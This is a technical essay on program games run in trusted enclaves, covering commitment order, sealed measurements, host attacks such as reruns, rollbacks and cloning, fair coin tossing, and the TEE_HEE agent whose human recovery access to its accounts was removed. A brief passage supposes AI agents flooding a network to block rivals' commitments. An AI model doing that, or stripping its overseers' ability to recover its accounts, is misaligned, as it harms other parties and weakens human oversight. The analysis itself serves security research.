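They also proved that, with conditional commitments and two players, going first is never worse than going second. This is not true of simple commitments. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who commits to rock loses, but one who commits to beating whatever the other plays wins.

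With three players, committing first can hurt a player even when commitments are conditional. In one example, two players have identical interests and a third has different ones. The weaker of the two allies gets a payoff of 1 by committing first, but 2 by committing last, after the stronger ally has made an effective threat.

Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021) argue in *Game theory on the blockchain* that a chance to commit first is never a disadvantage. This holds when the first move is an extra one, because a player can always deploy an empty program that commits it to nothing. It doesn't contradict the three-player example, where the ally who goes first gives up the last move to do so.

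In a program game, player 2 submits a program instead of an action, and no general method can determine what an arbitrary program will do. Player 1 doesn't need such a method because, as Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) point out in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, a program can require the other player to deploy one exact file and treat any other file as a refusal. An enclave can do the same by requiring one exact measurement.

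### The Prisoner's Dilemma with a first mover

Suppose player 1 launches and shows its program first, and assume for now that player 1 can't replace it. If programs can't randomise, player 1 has only four possible commitments.

| Player 1's commitment | Player 2's best reply | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Defect, for 5 instead of 3 | 0, 5 |
| Always defect | Defect, for 1 instead of 0 | 1, 1 |
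| Cooperate if player 2 does, otherwise defect | Cooperate, for 3 instead of 1 | 3, 3 |
| Defect if player 2 cooperates, otherwise cooperate | Defect, for 5 instead of 0 | 0, 5 |

Player 1 does best by choosing "cooperate if you do", and both players get a payoff of 3. The result is the same if player 2 goes first, so with deterministic programs neither player gains from moving first or second.

A randomised program can ask for more. Suppose player 1's program cooperates with probability q if player 2's program always cooperates, and otherwise defects. Player 2 expects 3q if it accepts this offer and 1 if it refuses, so it accepts as long as q is at least one third. Player 1 then expects

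3q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 2q.

With q = ½, player 1 gets 4 and player 2 gets 1.5. With q = ⅓, player 1 gets about 4.33 and player 2 gets 1. Player 2 does equally well there by accepting or refusing, so player 1 might offer q = 0.34 instead, which leaves 4.32 for player 1 and 1.02 for player 2. Player 1 can't get more than about 4.33, because player 2 can always secure 1 by defecting.

Harrenstein and colleagues had doubts about commitments to randomise, since nobody can tell from a single action which odds produced it. They suggested that an independent party could do the randomising. Readable code partly solves the problem because the odds are written in the program, provided the host can't rerun the program until it gets a favourable result.

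The outcome (4.33, 1) is the most lopsided plan that Tennenholtz's theorem allows, with the players swapped. Each player can secure 1 whatever the order, so choosing in sequence adds no outcomes to those of the simultaneous game. It selects the equilibrium that player 1 likes best from the many available. It also rules out mutual defection, which is an equilibrium when both choose at once, because a first mover has no reason to settle for it.

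Player 2 could resist if player 1 knew in advance that player 2 tends to refuse unequal offers. Suppose player 2 accepts an offer of q with probability 1/(2 − q) and otherwise defects. It then always accepts an equal offer (q = 1) and accepts an offer of one third 60% of the time. By offering one third, player 1 can expect 0.6 × 4.33 + 0.4 × 1 = 3, no more than an equal offer would bring. Player 2 loses nothing by refusing that offer, since it gets 1 either way. But player 1 has to believe, before picking a program, that player 2 will follow this policy, so player 2 needs a reputation or an even earlier commitment.

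### Commitments to plain actions

Making commitments in order can also help both players. *Sequential Commitment Games* (Arieli, Babichenko and Tennenholtz, 2015) studies a mediator who knows which moves a game allows but not what the players want. Before play starts, the mediator goes through the decision points in a fixed order and asks the player at each one whether it wants to commit to an action there. The commitments are voluntary and binding. They are also unconditional, so these players have less power than programs that read each other.

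Their first example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which player 2 sees player 1's action before choosing its own. Without commitments, both defect. Suppose player 2 commits to cooperating if player 1 cooperates. With the payoffs used here, player 1 then gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so both cooperate. An attested program on player 2's side could make this commitment without reading any code.

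The order of the questions can matter. In another of their games, player 1 goes left or right, and player 2 then picks one of two outcomes:

- after left, (1, 4) or (3, 3);
- after right, (0, 0) or (2, 2).

Suppose the mediator asks player 1 first. If player 1 commits to left, player 2 picks (1, 4). If player 1 makes no commitment, player 2 commits to answering left with (1, 4) and right with (0, 0), and player 1 again gets 1. So player 1 commits to right and both get 2, although both could have had 3.

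Arieli and colleagues found an order that avoids such waste in every two-player game. The mediator asks about a decision only after it has asked about all the decisions that could follow from it, and it finishes one branch of the game before starting the next. The result is always efficient, meaning that no other outcome is better for both players, but the payoffs may be unequal. In the game above, player 2 commits first under this order, and the result is (1, 4).

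They constructed a four-player game structure in which every order fails for some payoffs, but left open whether a suitable order always exists for three players. In one four-player example, all the players get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each. One player deliberately keeps the worse outcome in place because its threat against another player would stop working if the better outcome were available.

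Conditional commitments do better here. Harrenstein and colleagues proved that an efficient extortion exists for any number of players, whatever order they commit in. If some outcome is better for everyone, the players can keep all their threats and promise that outcome instead.

Simultaneous commitments to plain actions lack this guarantee even for two players. In the Prisoner's Dilemma where player 2 moves after player 1, mutual defection remains an equilibrium if both commit at once. In another game from Arieli and colleagues, every equilibrium with simultaneous commitments gives each player a payoff of 1, though both could have received 2. So a rule that hides the order can also remove something useful.

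### Relaunching without a deadline

All these results assume that a commitment can't be withdrawn. Landis and Schwartzbach have in mind smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and that their creators can't control after deployment. But an enclave's host can shut it down and launch a different program, so a quote doesn't show that the program now running will be the one that plays.

Suppose player 1 shows the program that offers to cooperate a third of the time, and player 2 accepts by launching a program that always cooperates. Player 1 can then relaunch with a program that always defects and get a payoff of 5. Player 2 should therefore accept with a program that cooperates only if the other enclave still has the measurement that player 2 saw. Neither player then gains by relaunching while the other's program stays the same. A program equilibrium is defined by this condition, so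 relaunching can stop at any program equilibrium.

Player 2's principal might instead watch for relaunches itself and switch to a defecting program when it notices one. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) mentions a framework for such cases, in which players settle tentatively on a strategy and a change of mind has some chance of being visible. If player 2 notices in time with probability r, a defecting relaunch gives player 1 an expected 5 − 4r. When both were getting 3, this deters player 1 only if r is above one half, so a check inside the program is much safer.

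With no deadline, the most lopsided equilibrium is the easiest for the player who gets less to abandon, because that player has the least to lose. At (4.33, 1), player 2 gets only what mutual defection would give it, so it loses nothing by shutting down its enclave, launching a one-third offer of its own, and waiting for player 1 to give in. Player 1 would lose 3.33 if both ended up defecting. At (3, 3), a player who tries the same thing risks 2 to gain 1.33.

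A principal can win such a standoff by showing that it is unable to relaunch, for example by registering its measurement with a service that accepts only one entry per player. But then each principal wants to register first. Suppose each can submit one of two programs. A demanding program cooperates 40% of the time if the other program is sure to cooperate, and otherwise defects. A flexible program accepts such an offer, and also cooperates with another flexible program. If both principals rush to register without seeing the other's entry, they face this game:

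| | Player 2 demanding | Player 2 flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 demanding** | 1, 1 | 4.2, 1.2 |
| **Player 1 flexible** | 1.2, 4.2 | 3, 3 |

This has the structure of Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Each player wants to be demanding if the other is flexible, and flexible if the other is demanding. In the equilibrium where both players use the same strategy, each is demanding with probability 6/7. Both are therefore demanding in about 73% of matches, and each expects a payoff of only 1.46.

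The clique program does better in this situation because it isn't flexible. A demanding program gets a payoff of 1 against it. So two principals who have agreed on the clique program have no reason to submit a demanding one, as long as neither can show its program before the other has chosen.

Landis and Schwartzbach illustrate the danger of late commitments with the sealed letters that British prime ministers write to submarine commanders, with instructions on whether to retaliate after a nuclear attack. An order to retaliate should deter an attack, but it would cause one if an enemy could read the letter and had already ordered a strike in response to such an order.

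Markets have similar problems. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024) considers several vendors offering an item to one buyer. Competition would normally push the price down. But a vendor that commits first, to a strategy that depends on the others' commitments, sells at full price and takes the entire value of the trade. *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) also assumes that the attacker commits first, and leaves open which equilibria exist when everyone can commit.

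Designers can sometimes write the rules of an interaction so that committing first gives no advantage. Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if letting players commit, in any order, does not change its equilibrium outcomes. They compared two escrow schemes, which hold a payment until a trade is complete, and found only one resilient. In the other, a seller who commits first can force the buyer to dispute the delivery of an item that arrived, and the buyer loses a deposit.

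Resilience in this full sense would be too strong a requirement for a program game, whose purpose is to let commitments replace mutual defection with a better outcome. A more suitable requirement is that the outcome should not depend on who commits first. The Prisoner's Dilemma meets this weaker requirement with deterministic programs but not with randomised ones.

### Intermediaries who see programs early

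A third party may also see the programs before they are final. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes how this happens on blockchains. Users send in transactions, which serve as their commitments, and a block producer decides which ones to include and in what order. Until then the transactions are visible but not final, so the block producer can simulate them and insert its own transaction just before or after them. The profit from this is called maximal extractable value, or MEV. Sun and colleagues compare it to an auctioneer who sees all the bids and then adds a fake one to raise the price.

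AI agents that negotiate through commitments will probably compete to be the first mover. An agent could, for instance, flood the network so that the mediator never receives the other agents' commitments.

Two enclaves may also have intermediaries, such as a company that relays their messages or a service that verifies quotes for them. Mihalcea and colleagues note that an outside verifier learns which machine is attesting to whom, and when. It may also see the measurements. If the verifier passed player 1's measurement to player 2 before player 2 had launched anything, it would turn a simultaneous game into a sequential one without player 1 knowing. As shown above, this leak does no damage if player 1 runs the clique program. An intermediary would do more harm by registering one principal's demanding program first and delaying the other principal's entry until that second principal had seen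 the program.

The principals could try to punish an intermediary they catch doing this. Sun and colleagues warn that monitoring and penalties work badly when a single violation can pay very well, and cite an incident on Ethereum that caused a $20 million loss.

### Exchanging sealed measurements

The principals can largely restore simultaneous choice by using a standard cryptographic commitment. Each principal chooses a program, computes its measurement m, draws a long random number r, and sends the other the hash H(m, r) before either reveals its program. The recipient can't work out m from the hash, and the sender can't later find a different program and random number that give the same hash. Without r, the recipient could hash the measurements of all likely programs and look for a match.

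The match then runs as follows.

1. The principals exchange their sealed values.
2. Each host launches its program and gives the enclave both sealed values, which the enclave includes in its quote.
3. The enclaves exchange quotes and random numbers. Each checks that the other's measurement and random number produce the other's sealed value, and that both quotes contain the same pair of sealed values.
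4. If any check fails, the program defects. Otherwise it goes on to choose its action.

If player 2 sees player 1's measurement and launches a new program, it won't match player 2's sealed value. Both programs are therefore fixed before either principal sees the other's, so the order of the quotes is again harmless. The quotes must include the sealed values because a host could give its own enclave false ones, as it could with other inputs.

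If player 2 has sealed the clique program, player 1 now gains nothing from a demanding program, because both players would defect and player 1 would get 1 instead of 3.

Sealing also removes the equilibrium selection that a known order provides. All the equilibria of the simultaneous game are possible again, including mutual defection, and the principals have to agree on one before they seal anything. Their talks are not binding, so player 1 can still insist on a lopsided plan and player 2 can still refuse it.

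Programs that contain each other's measurements are harder to seal because their principals must first exchange information about the code, such as the intermediate hashes in Chen and Zhang's scheme. If both sides already know all the candidate programs, this exchange reveals which ones they chose. Clique programs are easier to seal, as are proof-based programs that receive the other program's code during the match.

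A principal can also open its own envelope early, which is harder to prevent. Before player 2 has sealed anything, player 1 could send its sealed value, m, r and the source code of a demanding program. If player 2 believes that player 1 can't take the sealed value back, player 1 is the first mover again. The rules could void a sealed value if anyone other than its owner presents r before the deadline, which would make player 1 reluctant to reveal r. But player 1 could use attestation to get round this rule, by keeping r inside another enclave, which signs a statement that the sealed value contains the demanding program. Player 2 would then have good evidence of the commitment but couldn't cancel it.

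The protocol binds the principals only within one session. After seeing player 1's measurement, player 2 can refuse to open its envelope, blame a network fault, and ask to start again with a new sealed value. The nonce ties each quote to its session but doesn't show whether there were earlier sessions. The principals could agree that the match has only one session and that failing to open an envelope counts as defection, but they need someone to record the sessions and time the openings.

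Forough and colleagues describe BlockA2A, which combines attestation of the code that agents run with a blockchain record of what the agents did. A similar public log could accept one sealed value per player until a closing time. Its operators would see only hashes of the programs, so they couldn't tailor a program to the ones already submitted, but they could still keep player 2's value out until the log closed.

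## Inputs, restarts and randomness under the host's control

Once both principals have sealed their programs, neither can switch to another one. In Tennenholtz's model, they then have no further influence on the outcome, because the actions depend only on the two programs and, if the programs randomise, on fair random numbers. An enclave's action can also depend on the inputs its host supplies, how often the host runs or restarts it, and how many copies the host launches, none of which changes the measurement.

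### Secure remote execution

Subramanyan, Sinha and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Foundation for Secure Remote Execution of Enclaves*, defined what a processor should guarantee to someone whose program runs on another party's machine. They treat a run as a series of steps, at each of which the enclave can take input from memory outside the enclave, which the host can overwrite at any time, and from the processor's random numbers. The starting state and the sequence of inputs determine the run. The meaning of an enclave program e, written ⟦e⟧, is the set of its possible runs, one for each sequence of inputs.

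A platform provides secure remote execution if every run of e on it belongs to ⟦e⟧ and the host learns nothing about the run beyond an agreed set of observations, such as the outputs. Subramanyan and colleagues break this down into three properties:

- two enclaves with the same measurement behave identically on identical inputs;
- the host can influence a run only through its inputs;
- the host can't tell two runs apart if the agreed observations are the same.

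Their machine-checked proofs show that formal models of Intel's SGX and MIT's Sanctum processor have these properties, although the SGX model lets the host observe more. The first property holds only if the launch procedure prevents two addresses inside an enclave from pointing to the same piece of memory. Otherwise, an attacker could build two enclaves with equal measurements and different behaviour.

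The definition lets a host run e as often as it likes, stop it halfway, or never start it. Subramanyan and colleagues say users can easily defend against extra runs by not giving their secrets to other copies. That works for a cloud customer, who holds the secrets and doesn't own the machine. In a program game the host is the program's own principal, so the other side has to refuse to deal with the extra copies.

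### When an equilibrium survives

Let h stand for everything that player 1's host does with its enclave, including the inputs it supplies, the number of runs and copies, and the choice of which output to send. Let h₀ be the expected behaviour, which is a single run with true inputs. A host can depart from h₀ without submitting a different program, so the usual equilibrium check doesn't cover such departures. A program equilibrium is safe from them if, for every h, one of the following holds:

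- player 2's enclave notices the departure before it acts, and punishes it;
- the departure changes neither the odds of player 1's action nor the odds of what player 2's enclave sees.

In the first case player 1 gets no more than its threat point, and in the second it gets what it would have gotten anyway. So the action must not depend on any input, restart or copy that the other enclave can't see. If it does, the principal can deviate undetected. That is enough to break cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a principal gains from any hidden way to make its own program defect more often.

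Suppose two suppliers agree to cooperate as long as the market price of some material is above 100, and each enclave gets the price from its host. The price is 120, but player 1's host enters 90. Player 1's program defects, as it should at that price, and its attestation quote is valid. Player 2's program cooperates, so player 1 gets 5. The programs can prevent this by including the price in their attestation quotes and defecting unless the two prices match. A false price then leads to mutual defection, and player 1 gets 1 instead of 3.

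The enclaves could also accept only prices signed by an exchange that both sides trust. The signature has to cover the date, or the host could enter a genuine price from last month. Jangid, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Formal Verification of State Continuity for Enclave Programs*, found a mistake of this kind in BI-SGX, a platform for analysing medical data. Its enclave encrypted each record, but an ordinary database outside the enclave matched the records to their numbers. The host could therefore answer a request for one record with another, and the enclave would accept it because the encryption was genuine.

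### Running a randomised program three times

A host can't choose the random numbers that the processor supplies, but it can get new ones by running the program again. In the most lopsided plan for the Prisoner's Dilemma, player 2 always cooperates and player 1's program cooperates one time in three. If player 1's host runs the program three times and sends whichever output it prefers, it has to send "cooperate" only when all three runs produce it, which happens with probability (1/3)³ = 1/27.

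| Runs allowed | Chance that player 1 cooperates | Player 1 expects | Player 2 expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 4.33 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1/9 | 4.78 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1/27 | 4.93 | 0.11 |

Each of these runs belongs to ⟦e⟧ and carries a valid signature. Player 2 can secure a payoff of 1 by always defecting, so a principal who expects even one rerun won't submit the cooperative program. Both players then get 1. Player 1 would be better off if it could prove that it can't rerun its program.

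The plain clique program is safe, since it gives the same output on every run. A clique program that calls a language model may not be. If the model defects by mistake in 1% of runs, a host that can run it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one defection. If the host sends a defection whenever it gets one, its expected payoff is about 4.2, compared with 2.99 from a single run. This gives the principals another reason to use software that makes a model's output exactly repeatable.

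### Old state and extra copies

A program could try to prevent reruns by remembering that it has already drawn an action. In the model of Pass and colleagues, this works within a single enclave because the ideal machine keeps each enclave's memory safe between calls. *AGATE* (Martinico and Kohlweiss, 2025) points out that the model assumes several such features, including memory that the host can't tamper with, true random numbers, and a unique identifier for every enclave. Real products don't necessarily provide them all. In *AGATE*'s own model, a designer lists the features an enclave can use and the attacks its host can carry out, then proves a protocol secure for that combination.

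One of these attacks works because an enclave loses its memory when it shuts down. To continue later, it has to encrypt its state and have the host store it. The host can't read or forge the stored state, but it can return an older version. If the enclave saved its state just before drawing an action, the host can restart it from that point and have it draw again.

Martinico and Kohlweiss represent the saved states as a tree, following earlier work by Bhatotia and colleagues. Each call adds a state, and a dishonest host can resume from any state in the tree. It can go back and abandon the later state (a rollback) or keep both branches running (a fork). The host can also start a fresh copy, which requires no saved state. The standard model allows this, but each copy has its own identifier, which appears in its signatures, so another party can tell two copies apart if it checks.

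Developers often overlook the possibility that the host will run several copies of a program. Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications*, examined 72 proposals for systems based on SGX and found that roughly 20% were insecure when the host did this. Some of the insecure proposals already used hardware counters that can only go up, which protected them against rollback.

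Jangid and colleagues describe how a counter can fail. Hyperledger Sawtooth, a blockchain framework, can use a lottery to decide who publishes the next block. Each participant's enclave draws a random waiting time and issues a certificate when that time has passed. The participant with the shortest wait wins the lottery. A counter was supposed to limit each draw to one certificate. The enclave read the counter, checked that it still had the value recorded at the draw, issued the certificate, and only then increased the counter. Two copies of the enclave running at the same time could both read the old value before either increased it, so both could issue a certificate. The developers fixed this by having the enclave increase the counter before issuing the certificate.

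A single enclave can have the same problem if it runs several threads at once, a case that the proofs by Subramanyan and colleagues leave out. Jangid and colleagues found the problem in a program that lets patients withdraw access to their health data. The patient's device regularly signals that access is still allowed, and it numbers each signal higher than the last so that the enclave can reject old ones. A host could give the same signal to two threads at the same moment, get it accepted twice, and so extend its access to the data.

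### One output from one enclave

A one-shot game can avoid rollbacks if the match is short. Secure remote execution rules out rollback of an enclave's memory while it is running, so a match that finishes without a restart needs no saved state. Copies are harder to deal with. The fresh nonce in the handshake prevents a host from collecting outputs in advance and choosing among them, but the host can still pass the same nonce to a hundred copies, let each draw an action, and continue with the copy whose action it prefers.

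The draw therefore has to come after the other side has settled on one copy. For a program on player 1's side, the order would be roughly as follows.

1. Each copy creates its own key in memory and never saves it.
2. Player 2's enclave accepts one public key per match and sends back a confirmation that only the owner of that key can decrypt.
3. The chosen copy decrypts the confirmation and only then draws its action.
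4. It signs one action for the session and refuses all further calls.

Player 1's host can still launch a hundred copies, but 99 of them never draw an action. Player 2's host could also send several confirmations by launching extra copies, but player 2 has no reason to give player 1 more draws.

The host can still abort a session. If it can read the program's action before passing it on, it can abort whenever the program cooperates and ask for a new session. The program should therefore encrypt its action for the other enclave and show it to its own host only after the other enclave has confirmed receipt. The host then has to decide whether to deliver the message without knowing which action it contains.

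A match that lasts for days may need saved state. Martinico and Kohlweiss give a defence against rollback that requires a small amount of storage beyond the host's control. After each call, the enclave stores a hash of its current state there. At the start of the next call, it compares that hash with the state the host has loaded, and stops if they differ. They prove that any attempted rollback makes the enclave abort. The enclave stores a hash rather than its whole state because storage beyond the host's control is scarce.

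Hardware can also limit the number of copies. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) describes Keyfort, a design in which the platform does not start an enclave if one with the same measurement is already active. A program that needs several copies can set a maximum. But each platform checks only the enclaves it runs, so a principal with two machines can launch a copy on each. Two players in a program game would still need the confirmation step.

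### Private information

Some inputs are facts that only one principal knows, such as its costs. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends program games to cover them. In its model, a player's program reads the other programs, decides whether to disclose its principal's private information to each of them, and then picks an action.

Their main example is a territorial dispute. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong or weak. To put numbers on it, let the territory be worth 1 and let a war cost each side 0.1. A strong country 2 wins 80% of the time and a weak one 20%, and country 1 considers both equally likely. Either side can start a war, with these expected payoffs:

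| Country 2's army | Country 1 | Country 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Weak | 0.7 | 0.1 |

If both sides knew the army's strength, they could divide the territory and avoid the war. Country 2 could get 0.8 if it is strong and 0.2 if it is weak, which leaves each side 0.1 better off than fighting.

Country 2 could prove its strength by letting inspectors in, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point that country 1 could attack. DiGiovanni and Clifton show that a strong country 2 may therefore keep its information secret and go to war. Conditional disclosure solves this, because country 2's program reveals the information only to a program that will use it only to set the border. They also prove a folk theorem: programs with this ability can reach every feasible payoff that is individually rational, meaning that each player, given what it knows, gets at least what it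 could secure if the others punished it and kept their own information from it.

Attestation suits the conditional part well. Country 2's enclave can check the measurement of country 1's program, confirm that the program never passes the data on, and then send the data under the session key. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest a similar scheme in which AI agents place copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies inspect each other's full code and report only the resulting decisions, and the box deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything that another agent refused to disclose.

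However, the theorem also assumes that nobody can disclose false information, and attestation doesn't ensure this. The enclave has only the information its host enters. If a weak country 2 enters "strong", its enclave will pass this on with a valid quote, and the country gets 0.8 of the territory instead of 0.2.

Without verified disclosure, only an earlier folk theorem applies, which Forges published in 2013. It also requires payoffs to be incentive compatible, meaning that no player can gain by misreporting its information. This rules out peace in the example. In peace, country 2 wants as much territory as possible whether its army is strong or weak, so an incentive-compatible plan must give it the same share whichever it reports. A strong country 2 accepts no less than 0.7, which leaves at most 0.3 for country 1. But country 1 can expect ½·0.1 + ½·0.7 = 0.4 from war. Peace in every case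 would be possible only if country 1 thought the chance of a strong army was at least two thirds.

For the stronger theorem to hold again, someone other than the host has to vouch for the input. The two countries could agree on an inspector who signs a report, and country 2's enclave could accept only reports with that signature. The inspector, but not country 1, would see the weak point. The report should also name the session it is for. Otherwise a country that has had five inspections could enter the most favorable report.

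DiGiovanni and Clifton also turned their construction into programs that work with partners whose code is different. These extend Oesterheld's copying program and, with the same small probability e, cooperate or disclose unconditionally. A deviator can exploit this to gain at most u((1 − e)⁻² − 1), where u is the highest payoff in the game. For e = 0.05, that is about 11% of u. Both the theorem and the programs rely on a random signal that all players can use and none can influence.

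### A lottery that neither player controls

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) uses a game called fight-or-relinquish to show that players can do better with a shared random signal than by randomising separately.

| | Player 2 fights | Player 2 relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Player 1 relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Fighting is better for each player whatever the other does, so without commitments both fight and get 2 each. If exactly one relinquished, that player would get nothing and the other would get 10. If a fair coin decides who relinquishes, each player's expected payoff is 5.

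Separate randomisation can't give each player 5, because sometimes both fight and sometimes both relinquish. If each fights with probability p, each player's expected payoff is 2p² + 10p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 3.125 at p = ⅝. Tennenholtz's folk theorem requires independent randomisation, so it covers a payoff of 3.125 for each player but not 5.

Kalai and colleagues proved a folk theorem without this restriction. Their players choose commitment devices, which fix a player's action as a function of the other player's device. For example, a newspaper advertisement can promise to match any competitor's posted price. For every two-player game with finitely many actions, they construct a set of devices whose equilibria give all the individually rational payoffs that players could reach with a shared coin. Using a device is voluntary. A player can instead choose an action in the ordinary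 way, and the other player's device can't react to it.

Each device in the construction contains a plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If both devices contain the same plan, they add their two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. For example, 0.7 and 0.6 add up to 1.3, so the result is 0.3. In fight-or-relinquish, the plan could be that player 1 fights and player 2 relinquishes if the result is below ½, and the reverse otherwise. If the devices contain different plans, both players use their fallback action, which here is to fight.

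This is a jointly controlled lottery. If player 2 picks its number at random, with every value equally likely, the result is also equally likely to take any value, whatever number player 1 adds. So each player can make the lottery fair without trusting the other, and neither gains by picking its number in some other way. A player who names a different plan faces an opponent who fights, and gets at most 2. (A program can store only a limited number of digits, but a second theorem covers all plans whose probabilities are multiples of 1/n, for any whole number n.)

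The lottery also removes the advantage of rerunning a program. Each player picks its number before submitting the device, so running the devices again gives the same result. The program that cooperates one time in three could cooperate if the lottery's result is below one third. But the numbers have to stay secret until both players have chosen, because a player who sees the other's number first can pick its own to get the result it wants.

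Kalai and colleagues suggest sealed envelopes for this. In their example, two people want something they can't share, so each puts the number 1 or 2 in an envelope. If the numbers match, one of them gets it, and if not, the other does. For a cryptographic envelope, each person could publish a large number that nobody else can factor, made by multiplying either two or three primes, and reveal the factors later. Two enclaves could use the sealed hashes described earlier.

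### A free redo after an abort

Someone has to open an envelope first. If player 2 does, player 1 can work out the result before opening its own. If player 1 has lost, it can refuse to open its envelope and ask for a new toss, as a principal can with a sealed program.

If the rules allow one such redo, player 1 loses only if it loses both tosses, so it wins with probability ¾. Player 1's expected payoff is then 7.5 and player 2's is 2.5. With two redos, the expected payoffs are 8.75 and 1.25. Player 2 would then rather not take part, because it can secure 2 by fighting.

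Punishing an abort with mutual fighting doesn't solve the problem in this game, because a player who has lost the toss gets 2 by aborting and 0 by accepting the result. Player 1 therefore aborts whenever it loses, and expects ½·10 + ½·2 = 6, while player 2 expects ½·0 + ½·2 = 1. The threat of fighting gives a player reason to join the lottery, since an expected 5 from a fair toss is more than 2 from fighting, but it doesn't make a player accept a loss.

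Stronger cryptographic commitments don't make a coin toss fair, because one side always learns the result first. Pass and colleagues cite Cleve's proof that, without trusted hardware, no two-party protocol can guarantee a fair coin toss. They add that it remains impossible with enclaves that lack trusted clocks.

### Tossing a coin with a trusted clock

A single processor is enough if the host can't adjust the clock. In the protocol of Pass and colleagues, one party (here player 1) has the processor and the other needs only an ordinary computer.

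1. In rounds 1 and 2, player 1's enclave and player 2 agree on an encryption key.
2. In round 3, the enclave tosses a coin and sends the result to player 2 in encrypted form. Player 1's host carries the message but can't read it.
3. If player 2 has received nothing by the end of round 3, it tosses a coin of its own and uses that.
4. In round 4, the enclave shows its result to player 1.

Player 1 can block the message, but it must decide in round 3, before it knows who has won, so player 2 gets a fair coin either way. Player 2 learns the result first but can't use this advantage, because player 1 gets the result from its own enclave a round later. Launching extra copies doesn't help player 1 either, because each copy tosses its own coin and only one of them shares a key with player 2.

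In fight-or-relinquish, blocking the message lowers player 1's expected payoff if both players act on the coin they have. The two coins are then independent, so all four outcomes are equally likely and player 1 expects (2 + 10 + 0 + 0)/4 = 3 instead of 5. Player 2 can make blocking even less attractive by always fighting when no coin arrives, which reduces player 1's expected payoff to 1.

The protection comes entirely from the delay between rounds 3 and 4. If player 1's host could move the enclave's clock forward, the host would see the result in time to block it. The network also has to deliver honest messages within a round, because player 2 can't distinguish a late message from a blocked one.

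The coin must also stay secret inside the enclave. Pass and colleagues, and later Martinico and Kohlweiss, studied "transparent" enclaves, whose signatures are still reliable but whose random numbers leak to the host. With such an enclave, player 1 could read the coin in round 3 and block it whenever the toss went against player 1. Player 2 would then toss its own coin, so the final result would favour player 1 three times out of four. A clique program that relies only on signatures and comparisons would still work on the same hardware.

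## From output to action: overrides and aborted runs

A program game treats a program's output as the player's action, but an enclave that outputs "cooperate" has only produced a signed message. Someone still has to ship the goods, pay the money or send the file. Tennenholtz's model does not specify who does this. Between two companies, it is usually the principal, who may prefer to do something else.

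### Outputs that only announce

Suppose both principals run the clique program, both checks succeed, and both enclaves sign "cooperate". Each principal then carries out its real action by hand. Defecting still gives each a higher payoff whatever the other does, so both defect regardless of what their enclaves signed. The signed outputs are only announcements, and the principals are still playing the base game. Better programs can't prevent this, because the override comes after everything the programs can react to.

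In other games, an announcement can still help players settle on one of the base game's equilibria, though it can't make cooperation an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the race to register a demanding or a flexible program, if one side was demanding and the other flexible, they got 4.2 and 1.2 respectively. If the enclaves announce that player 1 will be demanding and player 2 flexible, neither principal gains by doing anything else.

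An unreliable override can still do damage. Suppose player 1's attempt succeeds with probability w, and its program cooperates as planned if the attempt fails. Player 1 then expects 5w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 2w, so any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile. If player 2's enclave detects a failed attempt in time to defect, player 1 expects 5w + (1 − w) = 1 + 4w, and the attempt is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than half the time.

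### Accounts that only the enclave controls

An output binds the principal if the action can happen only through something that the enclave alone controls, such as a signing key or an account. This is easiest with a key, which the program generates inside the enclave and never releases. The program puts the matching public key into the quote, so anyone who has read the program knows that the principal can't sign with the private key. The key has to be new, because a principal who made it elsewhere could have kept a copy and can't prove that they deleted every one.

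People set up most accounts, which makes the accounts harder to hand over to a program. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* describes how its developers handed over the accounts of TEE_HEE, an AI agent that posted on Twitter every 30 minutes from a machine protected by Intel's TDX. They wanted to prove that no human was writing the posts. With earlier agents of this kind, a person copied the model's text into Twitter, and followers had to trust that person. The developers had set up TEE_HEE's email and Twitter accounts and knew both passwords, so the program took over the accounts in several steps.

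1. The developers gave the enclave the email address and password. The program checked that the email account had no recovery options, then changed the password to one generated inside the enclave.
2. It logged in to Twitter and changed that password in the same way. It linked the Twitter account to the email account from step 1 and removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions.
3. It obtained a token that let it post through Twitter's programming interface.
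4. Immediately after the password reset, the enclave produced a quote with the name of the Twitter account in the free field.

Everything the program removed could have let the developers back into the account. They could have reset the password through a linked phone number or the old email account, or posted without a password through a connected app or an open session. The agent also had an Ethereum account, which required none of this work because a private key alone controls it.

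The developers could still switch off the machine. Seven days after launch, the program printed its account credentials to a log so that they could recover the account. The language model ran elsewhere, and Nous Research trusted a service called OpenRouter to run it faithfully. Although TEE_HEE had sole control of its account, whoever ran the model could have changed what it posted.

### The mechanism and its context

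Verification changes what Player 2 has to trust, but doesn't remove the need for trust. Player 2 has to trust the mechanism (the processor, the program and the key), which it can examine by reading the code and checking the quote. It also has to trust the context, meaning the facts about the world that no quote covers but that give whoever controls the key control of the action.

Suppose two companies share a mailing list and agree to send each subscriber at most one message a week. If both flood the list, subscribers leave. Each enclave has sole control of its principal's mailing account. Player 1 opens a second account and sends extra messages from there. Both programs cooperated and both quotes are valid, but player 1 gets 5 and player 2 gets 0. The mechanism worked as designed, but it depended on the original account being player 1's only way to reach the subscribers.

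Sole control of a key is therefore good evidence when cooperating means using that key, such as to make a payment, but weak evidence when it means refraining from something, because the principal may have other ways to do it.

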